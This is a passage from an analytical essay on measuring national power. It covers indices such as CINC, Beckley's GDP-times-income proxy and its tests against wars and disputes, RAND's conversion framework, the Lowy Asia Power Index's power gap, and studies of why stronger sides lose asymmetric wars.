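They agree much less on weights. Cline gave military capability 41 per cent of the material points in 1977 and 19 per cent in his last version, while Wang gave it 12 per cent of the total. An essay in The American Interest assigns it 40 per cent, with 25 for the economy, 20 for governance and 15 for social capital, measured partly by marriage rates and attendance at religious services. Each author can give reasons for the choice, but nothing in the lists shows whose weights are right. Höhn classifies the weights in 73 per cent of his 69 formulas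 as arbitrary. Another 17 per cent derive them entirely by mathematical or statistical procedures, and 10 per cent use surveys.

Leaving out weights and intangibles does not avoid the problem. In 1974 Richard Rosecrance and three colleagues ranked five European powers on 25 statistics for each year from 1870 to 1881, then added the ranks with equal weight. They deliberately left out anything subjective. France came first in 1870, the year Germany began to inflict a crushing defeat on it. The historian Paul Schroeder compared their method to a drunk looking for a lost coin under a street lamp because the light is better there. He argued that even bad weights would have been better than none.

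Schroeder also thought the index made the diplomacy of the decade after the defeat inexplicable. This objection is more serious because it concerns many events, while a single defeat does not prove the ranking wrong.

The choice of weights often has little effect on the ranking. The American Interest cites a RAND study that found complex indices almost always ranked countries in the same order as a single variable such as gross domestic product, military spending or energy consumption. One likely reason is that the resources go together, since a country with a large economy can usually afford a large army. Weights matter most for unusual countries, such as a rich state with a weak government or a poor one with a very determined population. Resources are also least likely to predict results for these countries.

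The lists are even less informative about how the elements interact. Cline assumed that will multiplies resources, and Wang assumed that national spirit adds to them, but neither tested this. A test would have to compare how much the same improvement in leadership or morale helps strong and weak states. Addition would be the better model if it helped both by the same amount, and multiplication would be better if the benefit grew in proportion to their resources.

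## Statistical tests of power indices against wars and disputes

Political scientists can test a power index by checking how often the side with the higher score won the war or dispute. They need a score for every state over many decades, which rules out most ratings of morale or leadership. They usually use either gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year, or the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

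### The Composite Index of National Capability

J. David Singer created CINC in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars since 1816. Researchers work out a state's share of the world total for six things and take the mean:

$$\text{CINC} = \frac{TPR + UPR + ISPR + ECR + MER + MPR}{6}$$

The six terms are the state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, primary energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel. A state with a tenth of each scores 0.10, and the scores of all states add up to 1. A state's score can therefore fall while its army and economy grow, if other states grow faster.

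In 2007 China had the highest score, 0.199, followed by the United States with 0.142 and India with 0.073. The United States accounted for more than two-fifths of the world's military spending that year, but military spending is only one of the index's six components. North Korea ranked above Canada and Saudi Arabia, and Eritrea ranked above Norway.

CINC counts population as an asset regardless of what the people produce. If a state had gained 100 million subsistence farmers in 2007, its share of the world's roughly 6.6 billion people would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points, and its CINC score by a sixth of that, or 0.0025. That is almost Sweden's entire score, and Sweden had a modern air force and its own arms industry.

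### Gross and net resources

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that GDP, CINC and military budgets are flawed because they measure gross resources, meaning total output or assets, without deducting costs. He divides these into production costs, such as materials and pollution; welfare costs, such as food and health care; and security costs, such as policing and border defence. Deducting them leaves net resources, which a government can use to influence other states.

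Wasting energy can even raise a country's CINC score. A steel plant that burns twice as much coal as another to make the same steel adds more to its country's energy score.

A full set of national accounts would be the best remedy. Layne, in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, describes the balance sheet that Beckley proposes in his book *Unrivaled*, with assets on one side and liabilities on the other. But nobody has the data to do this for enough countries and years, as Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, points out. For statistical tests Beckley therefore uses a proxy, which builds on an idea of the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

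$$\text{net resources} \approx \text{GDP} \times \text{GDP per capita} = \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

Suppose country A has a GDP of 10 trillion dollars and a billion people, while country B has 8 trillion dollars and 200 million people. Income per head is 10,000 dollars in A and 40,000 in B. Multiplying GDP in trillions of dollars by income per head in thousands of dollars gives A a net score of $10 \times 10 = 100$ and B a net score of $8 \times 40 = 320$. B has 44 per cent of their combined GDP but 76 per cent of their combined net score.

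The proxy does not subtract anything, so it can give odd results. If B annexed A and nobody's income changed, the enlarged country would have an economy of 18 trillion dollars, an average income of 15,000, and a score of 270. By this measure, B would be weaker after gaining a 10-trillion-dollar economy. That might be right for a conquest that cost more to police than it yielded, but the formula gives the same result for a voluntary union.

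Surplus domestic product, a measure Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, does subtract. *The Balance of Power and War* describes it as GDP minus the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive. If subsistence costs 1,000 dollars a head, A has a surplus of 9 trillion dollars and B has 7.8 trillion, so A is still ahead. Subtraction would give B its 76 per cent only if the amount subtracted were 8,000 dollars per person per year in both countries. That is far above subsistence, although a government might find it hard to push living standards much lower. So in this example, most of the adjustment in Beckley's proxy must represent something other than the cost of survival.

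### How often each measure picks the winner

Beckley compared the three measures on 54 wars between two states from 1816 to 2010, and on 276 militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. In each case, he checked whether the side with more resources won.

| Measure | Wars predicted correctly | Disputes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
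| GDP × GDP per capita | 78% | 70% |

A coin would be right half the time, so all three measures contain real information about who wins. They also leave a good deal unexplained. The net proxy picked the loser in about 12 of the 54 wars. (Beckley's answer to scholars who find that resources predict almost nothing is that they used gross measures.)

The advantage of the net proxy in wars is small in absolute terms. It got about five more wars right than GDP did, and about four more than CINC. Only wars in which two measures pick different winners can show which is better. Suppose, as the most favourable case for Beckley, that the net proxy was right in five such wars and GDP in none. If the two measures were equally good, each of the five would be a coin toss, and one measure or the other would win all five with probability

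$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{16}$$

That evidence is suggestive but well short of proof. It is even weaker if GDP correctly predicted the outcomes of some wars that the net proxy got wrong.

The dispute results rest on more cases. A gap of six percentage points is about 17 disputes, which is less likely to be luck. But many disputes involve the same pairs of states, so these 17 are weaker evidence than 17 unrelated disputes would be. Reardon also notes that disputes involving Russia and China account for a large share of those where the net measure did better. He suspects that GDP and CINC may do well enough for states that are not both populous and poor, and he thinks Beckley overstates the case in calling gross indicators "logically unsound" and "empirically unreliable". Indicators that bad would be unlikely to predict the outcomes of 64 per cent of disputes.

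Beckley also reran 24 published studies that had used power as a variable, replacing the original measure with his net proxy. It fitted the data better than CINC in 17 of them, but better than GDP in only 11. Fit is also an indirect test, because many studies include power only as a control. Emma Ashford of the Cato Institute, a contributor to the roundtable that Layne introduced, complains that scholars include such controls almost automatically, without asking whether the number measures what they need.

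*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) is more critical of CINC. It found that the capability ratio, one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how disputes end. This test is harder than Beckley's because it includes stalemates, the most common outcome. A lopsided ratio may help predict which side would win but not whether the dispute will end in a stalemate.

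Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new score from the same underlying data. It predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio did. Much of CINC's weakness therefore comes from averaging its six statistics, which loses much of the information in them. A state's steel output might matter a lot in one decade and little in another, or only when its army is also large, and a fixed average misses this. The new score is less helpful for explaining conversion, because a complicated model can predict well without showing which resource a government lacked.

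### Four great-power rivalries

Reardon finds Beckley's case studies more persuasive than the statistics. Beckley chose rivalries in which gross and net measures gave very different results, and in each one the net measure matched events better.

Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60, although China had the larger economy. The economist Angus Maddison put China's GDP in 1870 at about 190 billion dollars in 1990 prices and Britain's at about 100 billion. Income per head was about 530 dollars in China and 3,190 in Britain. Beckley's formula therefore gives Britain roughly three times China's net resources. Subtracting subsistence costs from GDP also puts Britain ahead here. If survival cost 400 dollars per person a year, as Maddison assumed, keeping some 360 million people alive took most of China's output and left a surplus of less than 50 billion dollars. Britain's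 surplus was almost 90 billion.

The rivalry between Japan and China is a less clear case. When they went to war over Korea in 1894, China had almost ten times Japan's population. Japanese troops took Pyongyang in September, and the Japanese navy defeated China's northern fleet off the Yalu River two days later. China's southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war. By February 1895 Japan had destroyed or captured the rest of the northern fleet, and in April China agreed to hand over Taiwan and pay a large indemnity. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and occupied much of eastern China after 1937.

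GDP gives no hint of this. On Maddison's estimates, the Chinese economy was five times the size of Japan's in 1890. Beckley's explanation is that a huge, poor population consumed most of the output and was expensive to govern, so little remained for fighting Japan. Income per head was about 1,010 dollars in Japan and 540 in China, which reduces the Chinese lead to

$$\frac{205 \times 540}{41 \times 1{,}010} \approx 2.7$$

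The net proxy comes closer to the outcome than GDP does, but on these figures it still gives the losing side the higher score. The costs Beckley describes therefore cannot fully explain China's defeat in the war that began in 1894. The Chinese government could not get its own fleets to fight together, so it had a problem of organisation as well as of surplus resources.

The proxy fits the war that began in 1937 better. China's GDP was still well above Japan's, but Japan's income per head had risen to about four times China's, so the formula gives Japan more than twice China's net resources. Japan won most of the large battles and took the capital, Nanjing, within six months. However, its advantage in net resources was not enough to make China accept its terms. The Chinese government moved inland and was still fighting when the United States defeated Japan in 1945.

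Germany and Russia had economies of almost equal size in 1913, but Germany's income per head was about two and a half times Russia's. Germany forced Russia out of the First World War in 1918 while also fighting Britain and France.

According to Shaw's *The Topography of Geopolitics*, the Soviet Union overtook the United States on CINC in the late 1960s and still had the higher score when it began to fall apart. On net measures, its position had been declining for years. Reardon observes that high costs do not fully account for the decline. The Soviet Union spent 2 to 3 per cent of its GDP on military research and development, yet it was a generation or more behind in fifteen of the twenty most critical military technologies.

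The loser in each of the four rivalries was either China or Russia. Any lasting weakness that the two countries shared, such as corrupt administration or poorly educated soldiers, would produce the same pattern, whatever their welfare and security costs. Four more rivalries with different losers would be stronger evidence than a longer history of these four.

### The wars that never happened

Testing an index on wars is also difficult because states do not fight at random. If both governments can see who would win, the weaker one has good reason to concede before fighting starts. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that uncertainty is a necessary condition of war. He writes that researchers may become good at predicting which states will have a crisis, but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

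Beckley's data on wars therefore probably include few of the most one-sided contests. When a small country gives in to a large one without a fight, the side with more resources wins, but the case does not appear in a list of wars. The 68 to 78 per cent success rates may so understate how often that side gets its way. Lists of militarised disputes include some of the missing cases, but they also leave out countries that never dare to start a dispute.

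This selection might also affect the comparison between measures. If leaders judge one another by visible size, poor, populous countries will tend to fight when they should have conceded, because both they and others overrate them. Such wars would make GDP look worse and the net proxy look better than they would across all conflicts of interest. If leaders have a good sense of net resources, the bias is reversed. To tell which bias is present, a researcher would need to know what the leaders believed before they fought, as well as the win rates.

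### What income per head stands for

Beckley multiplies by GDP per capita to penalise countries with high costs. But rich countries also tend to have better schools, more capable officials and more advanced industry, all of which help an army fight. Layne notes that Beckley himself uses income per head as a proxy for military efficiency. Both explanations predict that the richer side will do better than expected from its GDP, so the test results cannot distinguish between them.

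The two readings imply different policies. If costs are the problem, a poor country could become stronger by holding down consumption. If income per head reflects skill and institutions, holding down consumption would not fix the underlying weakness, and might make it worse by cutting spending on schools. The second reading also makes the net proxy partly a measure of conversion, since countries that turn a given amount of money into more effective force would score higher.

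Surplus domestic product can help separate the cost explanation from the skill explanation, because it deducts subsistence but does not account for skill. If it predicted wars as well as Beckley's proxy does, costs would be the better explanation. Oil exporters provide another test, since many became rich without developing the industries and institutions that usually accompany wealth. They should fight about as well as other countries with the same income and population if the cost explanation is right, and worse if the skill explanation is right.

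Ashford objects that the proxy omits investment flows, human capital and security costs, which Beckley's own argument treats as important. She is right that the formula has no separate term for any of them. But human capital probably affects the score indirectly, since educated workers earn more, and this is why the results are hard to interpret. Security costs are a bigger gap, because two countries with the same GDP and population get the same score even if one has peaceful neighbours and the other has a civil war.

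Detailed accounts would solve this problem, but they would again depend on the analyst's judgement. Ashford found that Beckley counted domestic security costs for China but left out the American National Guard, reasoning that state budgets pay for it. He also left out a separate fund for American war spending. He treated natural resources as an asset for the United States but marked Russia down for depending on oil and gas. Ashford says that each choice has some justification but that the choices are inconsistent.

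### Rivals with few net resources

The Soviet Union is an awkward case for both the net measure and CINC. Joshua Shifrinson of Boston University points out that, on Beckley's own data, the United States had nearly nine times the Soviet Union's net resources, yet the Soviet Union competed with it for more than forty years. Shaw makes the same point about Japan, which was far behind the United States in 1941 but posed a serious threat in the Pacific.

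Both countries lost in the end, as the net measure would predict. But they could compete for as long as they did partly because a government can choose how much of its output to use. Japan accepted severe hardship at home to supply its forces, and Shaw notes that it threatened American interests in only one region. Shifrinson adds that Germany and the Soviet Union both became great powers while often suppressing the welfare needs of their people. Welfare costs therefore depend partly on policy. Reardon gives North Korea as a current example, though he thinks a government that takes too much from its people will eventually endanger its own stability.

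Beckley replied that the Soviet Union was much closer to the United States in power than China is today. He put both the Soviet and Chinese economies at roughly 60 per cent of the American one in dollar terms, but Soviet income per head at 50 per cent of the American level and Chinese income per head at only 20 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives the Soviet Union 30 per cent of American net resources and China 12 per cent.

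Shaw used the same formula and reached the opposite conclusion. With data from the Maddison Project, he found that China had about 24 per cent of American net resources in 2018, well ahead of the Soviet Union at any time in the Cold War. The results differ because Beckley's reply uses dollar values for GDP, while the Maddison data adjust for lower prices in China. The formula squares GDP, which magnifies any difference between the estimates. Beckley's measure can therefore support either side on the question he most wanted to answer, which is how China compares with earlier rivals of the United States.

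Shaw also projected the measure using United Nations population forecasts and OECD economic forecasts. In this projection, China's net resources reach about 80 per cent of America's by 2040 and then level off, while India's reach about 50 per cent by 2060. He presents this as an extension of current trends rather than a prediction, because the OECD forecasts assume no major policy changes and are optimistic about China.

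### What one number leaves out

Kitchen distrusts single-number indices of net power as well as gross power. He argues that scholars devised aggregates like CINC to study broad patterns over long periods, such as whether states form alliances against the strongest, and that the aggregates have had mixed success even there. In his view, using them to judge whether a government can get its way on a particular issue is a category mistake. CINC's equal weights are as much a choice as the weights in the expert lists, and more elaborate indices, such as the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index, still depend on such choices. In practice, people check an index by asking whether its ranking looks plausible.

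The components have problems of their own. Military spending measures what goes in, so cost overruns, corruption and higher pensions for veterans all raise it without adding to a country's strength. One year's spending also misses the ships and aircraft that a country bought earlier. GDP figures can change for purely statistical reasons. In 2014 Nigeria updated the way it calculated GDP, and the total rose by 89 per cent overnight. Kitchen remarks that no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, though many formulas imply it. Beckley's formula does worse than most here. Nigeria's population had not changed, so its score would have been multiplied by

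$$1.89^2 \approx 3.6$$

These objections apply more strongly to using an index to judge one country or contest than to Beckley's tests. Random errors in GDP usually make a measure predict less well, and his proxy still predicts better than chance. A researcher comparing hundreds of disputes can tolerate errors that would mislead a government planning for one. Kitchen accepts that statistics can describe particular capabilities accurately, but thinks that adding them up works better within economics, finance and technology, where prices provide a common unit, than for armed forces.

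He also worries about governments that start to pursue the measure itself. During the Vietnam War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead to measure progress. A government that believed in CINC could similarly raise its score by making more steel, whether or not it needed the steel.

The value of steel has changed since 1816. In 1983 the chief of the Soviet General Staff said that "numbers of troops and weapons mean little" and that modern military power depended on computers, which the Soviet Union could not make widely available. His country was ahead of the United States on CINC at the time. Mauro Gilli of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology argues in the same roundtable that another technological revolution could change the sources of power again. China's shrinking workforce looks like a weakness now, but having fewer people to employ might become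 an advantage if machines took over most work. Beckley expects the United States to benefit more because it already leads in artificial intelligence and the other industries involved. His tests cannot settle this because they cover wars up to 2010, when people still did nearly all the thinking.

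## Assessment frameworks that measure conversion separately

Beckley's tests could not show whether rich countries do well in war because their costs are lower or because they are better organised. To find out, an analyst would need a measure of organisation that does not depend on income or on who won. Researchers at RAND tried to design one in 2000 by examining the institutions that turn a country's resources into armed forces. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, instead infers conversion from the difference between a country's resources and its influence.

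### From national resources to military capability

Standard indices rated the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers before the Soviet Union collapsed and Iraq's forces proved ineffectual in war. The US Army's intelligence staff later commissioned a RAND study, *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), which argues that the indices went wrong by treating countries as containers and counting what was in them. The study divides national power into three realms: national resources, national performance and military capability.

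National resources consist of technology, enterprise, human resources, financial capital and physical resources. In a handbook for analysts that accompanies the study, Tellis and colleagues keep traditional measures such as population and GDP, because a country has to pass certain thresholds in them to become an important power. They add measures of how well a country can absorb and use scientific knowledge. For instance, they include entrepreneurship under enterprise because an invention that nobody develops adds nothing to a country's power.

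Resources are latent power until national performance makes them usable. The first part of national performance is external constraints, meaning pressure from other states. A government with a dangerous neighbour has a strong reason to reform its army, while a safer one may leave similar resources idle.

The second part, infrastructural capacity, is the state's ability to set goals and carry them out. Self-control is its ability to settle on national goals, which a government of warring factions lacks. Social control is its ability to make society go along with those goals, for instance by collecting taxes in distant provinces. A state can have one without the other. A dictator may decide quickly but be unable to collect taxes outside the capital, while a government that collects taxes well may be unable to agree on how to spend them.

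The third part is ideational resources. Tellis and colleagues divide these into instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people choose means to their ends, and substantive rationality, which concerns the ends themselves.

Tellis and colleagues focus on military capability, the output in their framework, because they assume that countries will continue to express power ultimately through their ability to fight. This output also feeds back into the other realms. In their account, a country first dominates a wave of economic innovation and uses the proceeds to build effective forces, which then protect its economic lead and uphold an international order that suits it. This is plausible, but it makes causes hard to separate. If a rich country has a capable state, for example, either the wealth or the state could have produced the other.

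### Conversion inside the armed forces

The same pattern applies within the military. The government supplies strategic resources: budgets, soldiers, bases, research and testing institutions, a defence industry and a stock of weapons. Conversion capability determines how much combat proficiency the armed forces gain from these resources. Tellis and colleagues assess proficiency separately for land, sea and air warfare.

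Conversion capability has five components, and an analyst can look for evidence of each in peacetime:

- Threats and strategy. An army prepares for the enemies its government expects, so it can be very well prepared for the wrong war. One sign of trouble is a budget that does not match the threats named in official strategy.
- Civil-military relations. A ruler who fears a coup may promote officers for loyalty and stop units from training together. It helps to know how commanders get their jobs and whether they can safely give political leaders bad news.
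- Foreign military ties. Armies learn from one another. Tellis and colleagues are interested in how dense these ties are, which an analyst can estimate from joint exercises and the number of officers trained abroad.
- Doctrine, training and organisation. Doctrine is an army's shared idea of how to fight. Manuals set it out, but large exercises are better evidence of whether units can follow it.
- Capacity for innovation. Some forces change their methods only after a defeat. A force that promotes officers who argue for new methods, and runs trials that might embarrass its leaders, is more likely to change in time.

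This scheme is attractive mainly because analysts can rate doctrine and officers before a war, which leaves less room for the easy excuses Baldwin complained about.

The five components can't simply be added together, because a serious weakness in one can waste strength in the others. The US Army of the 1960s would probably have scored well on training and foreign ties, but it failed in Vietnam largely because of its strategy. The plus sign between strategic resources and conversion capability in Tellis and colleagues' diagram can't mean literal addition either, because an army with superb doctrine and no soldiers has no combat proficiency.

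### Technical talent, stage by stage

China has more than three times as many research and development staff as the United States, according to Lowy figures in *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In RAND's scheme, these people start as human resources. They need laboratories, capital and firms to turn their skill into technology.

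National performance then affects how much of that technology serves the state. The government has to recognise which technologies matter and fund them, and engineers have to be willing to work on them rather than emigrate or take civilian jobs. Those who join weapons laboratories and arms firms become part of the military's strategic resources. A new missile still adds little until the armed forces have worked out how to use it, trained crews and reorganised units around it. These steps increase the country's combat proficiency, which may not help it in a dispute over tariffs.

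Losses along the way can cancel a large lead. Suppose country A has 3 million engineers and country B has 1 million. A preserves half the value of its talent at each of three stages, and B preserves three-quarters. Measured in millions of engineers, they end up with

$$3 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.38 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

so B comes out slightly ahead. If A raised just one of its stages to three-quarters, it would have 0.56 and regain the lead. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that losses multiply, which nobody has established. But it shows why a headcount of engineers says little by itself, and the same would be true of an AI that did only the engineers' work.

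### Why RAND's researchers gave no total score

Tellis and colleagues designed their framework for studying a few countries closely, one at a time, and regional specialists can add what they know. They rejected any "automatic computation" of a country's power, arguing that a framework simple enough to produce a score would have to leave out most of the detail. The army wanted to know whether particular countries were about to become serious rivals, and a ranking doesn't explain why a country is weak or what might change that. Tellis and colleagues also admit that some of the data may be too difficult to collect.

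RAND's template doesn't produce a total score, which makes sense for an intelligence agency but makes the framework hard to test. Beckley could test his proxy on 54 wars because it gives one number per country. Two analysts could fill in RAND's template identically and still disagree about who would win, because it has no rule for weighing good training against bad strategy. Researchers could still partly test the framework by rating the five conversion components for both sides of past wars, using only what observers knew beforehand, and checking whether the ratings improve on predictions from GDP.

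### The 2005 workshop

Policymakers like measures that reduce national power to a single number. Before RAND's 2005 workshop, the CIA's Strategic Assessments Group had produced one from GDP, population, defence spending and a less precise factor for technological innovation. It gave the United States about 20 per cent of global power, the European Union and China about 14 per cent each, India 9 per cent and Russia 2 per cent. According to Treverton and Jones, officials in Washington received the work with great interest, "including at the most senior level".

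Apart from the innovation factor, this estimate has little to do with conversion. The workshop therefore assigned conversion to a separate discussion group, which was to explain how and why it differs between states and recommend an indicator. One question for the group was whether an insecure state, such as Taiwan, converts resources differently from a safer one. If it does, analysts can't treat conversion as a fixed national trait, because it would change with the threat.

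Treverton and Jones note that applying the framework of Tellis and colleagues takes so much data that analysts need to concentrate on a handful of critical factors. They also discuss influence exerted without military force, which an analyst who measured only combat proficiency would miss. Their example is the treaty banning land mines, for which non-state groups working with medium-sized countries set both the terms and the deadline.

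### The Lowy power gap

The Asia Power Index, which the Lowy Institute has published since 2018, scores 27 countries and territories on eight measures. Four cover resources: economic capability, military capability, resilience and future resources. *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025) describes these as what countries have. The other four cover influence: economic relationships, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence. The overall score, out of 100, is a weighted average in which resources count for 55 per cent and influence for 45.

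In the 2026 Lowy Asia Power Index, published in November, the United States scored 78.9 and China 73.6, the smallest difference since the index began, according to Makhana Mornings' *Lowy Asia Power Index 2026* (2026), an article on an Indian business site. India scored 40.5, Japan 38.6 and Russia 32.2.

Lowy also calculates each country's power gap, which is its actual overall score minus the score expected for its level of resources. Lowy finds the expected score using linear regression, which fits a straight line through the 27 results. In 2025 Japan and Australia were furthest above the line, and North Korea and Russia were furthest below it.

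| Country | Overall score, 2025 | Expected from resources | Power gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 38.8 | 27.5 | +11.3 |
| Australia | 31.8 | 23.7 | +8.1 |
| Singapore | 26.8 | 21.6 | +5.2 |
| China | 73.7 | 73.3 | +0.4 |
| United States | 80.4 | 82.0 | −1.6 |
| India | 40.0 | 44.0 | −4.0 |
| Russia | 32.1 | 38.9 | −6.8 |
| North Korea | 12.8 | 21.0 | −8.2 |

Readers can work out the line from the published scores. Let $R$ be a country's resource points, the part of its overall score that comes from the four resource measures. For the seven highest-ranked countries, the 2025 figures fit this equation to within about 0.1:

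$$\text{expected score} \approx 3.85 + 1.66R$$

Japan scored 25.4 for economic capability, 30.1 for military capability, 34.3 for resilience and 11.2 for future resources. The first two have a weight of 17.5 per cent each and the others 10 per cent each, so

$$R = 0.175 \times (25.4 + 30.1) + 0.10 \times (34.3 + 11.2) \approx 14.26$$

and the expected score is 27.5. Resource points count equally in the expected and actual scores, so the gap comes entirely from influence. Japan earned 24.6 influence points, while its resources predict only 13.3.

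### What the residual contains

Patton and Sato say that a country's distance from the line shows how well it converts resources into influence. But this distance is a residual, so it reflects everything that affects the result and is missing from the model, and skill at conversion is only one possible factor.

Some of Patton and Sato's explanations have little to do with skill. They attribute Taiwan's gap of −3.7 to its lack of formal diplomatic recognition and its exclusion from important international forums, and Russia's gap to its position on the edge of Asia. Lowy counts the whole Russian army, much of which is fighting in Ukraine, but counts Russian influence mainly within Asia. In Dahl's terms, the index restricts the domain of influence but not the resources.

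North Korea may have the wrong kinds of resources. Roughly nine-tenths of its resource points come from military capability and resilience, which includes nuclear deterrence. Lowy's line treats a point earned with missiles as equal to a point earned with technology or finance. This assumes that resources are fungible, which Baldwin denied. A large negative gap could therefore reflect a country's mix of resources as easily as its use of them.

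India's gap depends partly on forecast resources, which it can't be expected to have converted yet. Lowy's measure of future resources uses projections for 2035 and 2050, including Beckley's formula applied to forecast GDP. India scored 55.0 on this measure but 27.1 for its present economic capability. If it had scored 27.1 on both, its resource points would have been 2.8 lower and, with the line held fixed, its gap would have been about −2.2 instead of −4.0.

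Changes in the gap can also mislead. Japan's gap improved in 2025 even though the country had been through several prime ministers in quick succession and experts rated its foreign policy less highly. Its resources had weakened while its economic and cultural ties held up, perhaps because it built many of those ties when it was relatively richer. India's negative gap grew after its performance in Operation Sindoor, launched in May 2025, probably led experts to rate its armed forces more highly. Lowy counts training, command and combat experience as resources, and India's diplomatic and defence ties did not improve to match. RAND's scheme would count better training and command as better conversion.

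The small gaps for the United States and China are also less informative than they look. Both countries have far more resources than the other 25, so they pull the fitted line towards themselves. They would probably have fairly small gaps even if they used their resources unusually well or badly.

The larger gaps are not just random error. The Lowy Institute's *Asia Power Index 2018 Key Findings* (2018) called Singapore, Australia and South Korea overperformers and North Korea, Russia and Taiwan misfits, and all six were still on the same side of the line in 2025. But persistence doesn't show whether skill or circumstance is responsible for a gap, because a lack of diplomatic recognition can last as long as a skilled foreign ministry.

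A sudden change of policy is better evidence, because geography stays the same. American diplomatic influence fell by 6 points to 76.7 in 2026, its largest drop on record. Marston and Sato (2026), in *United States stumbles*, attribute the fall to the war with Iran and other unpopular decisions, including tariffs. At the measure's 2025 weight of 10 per cent, the fall accounts for 0.6 points of the United States' overall decline that year, or two-fifths of it. That looks like worse conversion, although the measure relies partly on the opinions of experts, who may be judging leaders by results. American resources also changed. Shen reports that the war affected weapons stockpiles and shifted forces to the Middle East, which reduced the country's military lead in Asia.

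## Studies of wars that the stronger side lost

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000 men. After 1946 it deployed nearly 200,000 men there and lost. The United States later sent 500,000 to Vietnam and also had to withdraw. Scholars have attributed such results to differences in resolve, strategy and skill. Beckley argues that researchers have also often misjudged which side was stronger.

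### Who has more at stake

The figures for Indochina come from *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975), which starts from what each side could do to the other. The guerrillas could not invade France or the United States, while foreign troops were already occupying the guerrillas' country. The war was total for the guerrillas, who put winning it before everything else, but limited for the foreign power, where it had to compete with public welfare and every other use of money and attention. Even at the peak in 1968, fewer than one American in 400 was serving in Vietnam. The United States had many more people to send, but no government could have persuaded the country to send them.

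The guerrillas could therefore win without destroying the foreign army, as long as they survived and kept inflicting losses until the war divided their opponent at home. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." An army that spreads out to control territory is vulnerable to attack, but if it concentrates, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops eases both problems but makes the war more expensive and less popular.

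On this account, battles matter mainly for their political effects. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 per cent of French forces in Indochina, but it left the French government unable to continue the war. In Algeria the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital, partly by using torture. News of the torture strengthened opposition in France, which gave up Algeria a few years later.

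Mack insists that this loss of will comes from the structure of the conflict, not from bad generals. If so, the stakes should predict who gives up, but they are not always obvious beforehand. Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 could not threaten to invade the Soviet Union either, and Soviet troops crushed resistance in both. Mack explains that Soviet leaders saw the two countries as a vital buffer and feared that ideas from there would spread. That is plausible, but an analyst can explain any result by raising the estimate of a large state's stakes whenever it perseveres.

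Portugal is better evidence for his argument. He finished the article while Portugal was still a dictatorship fighting to keep its African colonies. He argued that even under a regime that suppressed protest, the elite would be divided over the costs of such a war. In April 1974, Portuguese officers overthrew the government, and its successors gave the colonies independence.

This is one success, and most of his other examples are wars after 1945 that the insurgents won. Mack thought there were too few wars of this kind for a statistical test. His cases show how a difference in resolve can decide a war, but they can't show how often it does.

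### Whether the strategies match

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, got round the shortage of cases by going back to 1800. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, and called an actor strong if its product was at least ten times its opponent's. Because strong states have commitments elsewhere, he then halved the strong side's product, which makes the threshold 5 to 1. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, with people and troops in millions, the ratio was

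$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 194 \times 2.5}{19 \times 0.256} \approx 50$$

The threshold is lower than it sounds. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent would meet it, because $3.2 \times 3.2 \approx 10$. The calculation doesn't include wealth or the quality of weapons.

The weak side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, which numbered 196 according to The American Interest. Arreguín-Toft thinks the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. He distinguishes direct strategies, which attack the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its army, from indirect ones, which attack its will to fight. Guerrillas attack the enemy's will by wearing down its soldiers while avoiding pitched battles. Strong states do it through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians.

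A weaker army has no protection when it meets a stronger one head-on, but guerrillas can avoid a conventional army's attacks and gain time. The stronger side's public expects a quick victory, so delay causes the political trouble that Mack described. Barbarism can defeat guerrillas by destroying the popular support they depend on, although Arreguín-Toft adds that it backfires if the aim is lasting political control.

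| Strategies | Strong side won | Weak side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite approaches | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. But opposite approaches were rare. His figures for four successive periods imply that they occurred in only about 22 of 170 wars. The weak side's wins therefore divide roughly as follows:

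$$0.63 \times 22 \approx 14 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.24 \times 148 \approx 36$$

Using a different strategy from the strong side's greatly improved a weak side's chances of winning, but nearly three-quarters of weak-side victories came in wars where the strategies matched, which the strong side should win according to the theory.

The theory also explains little of the trend over time. Weak actors won about 12 per cent of these wars before 1850 and more than half of them after 1950. Over the same period, the share of wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9 to 22.2 per cent. If the win rates in the table stayed constant, that change would add

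$$(0.222 - 0.059) \times (0.63 - 0.24) \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 percentage points, out of a rise of roughly 40. Arreguín-Toft mentions two rival explanations, the growth of nationalism and the spread of modern small arms. Either could have made conquered people harder to rule whatever strategy they used.

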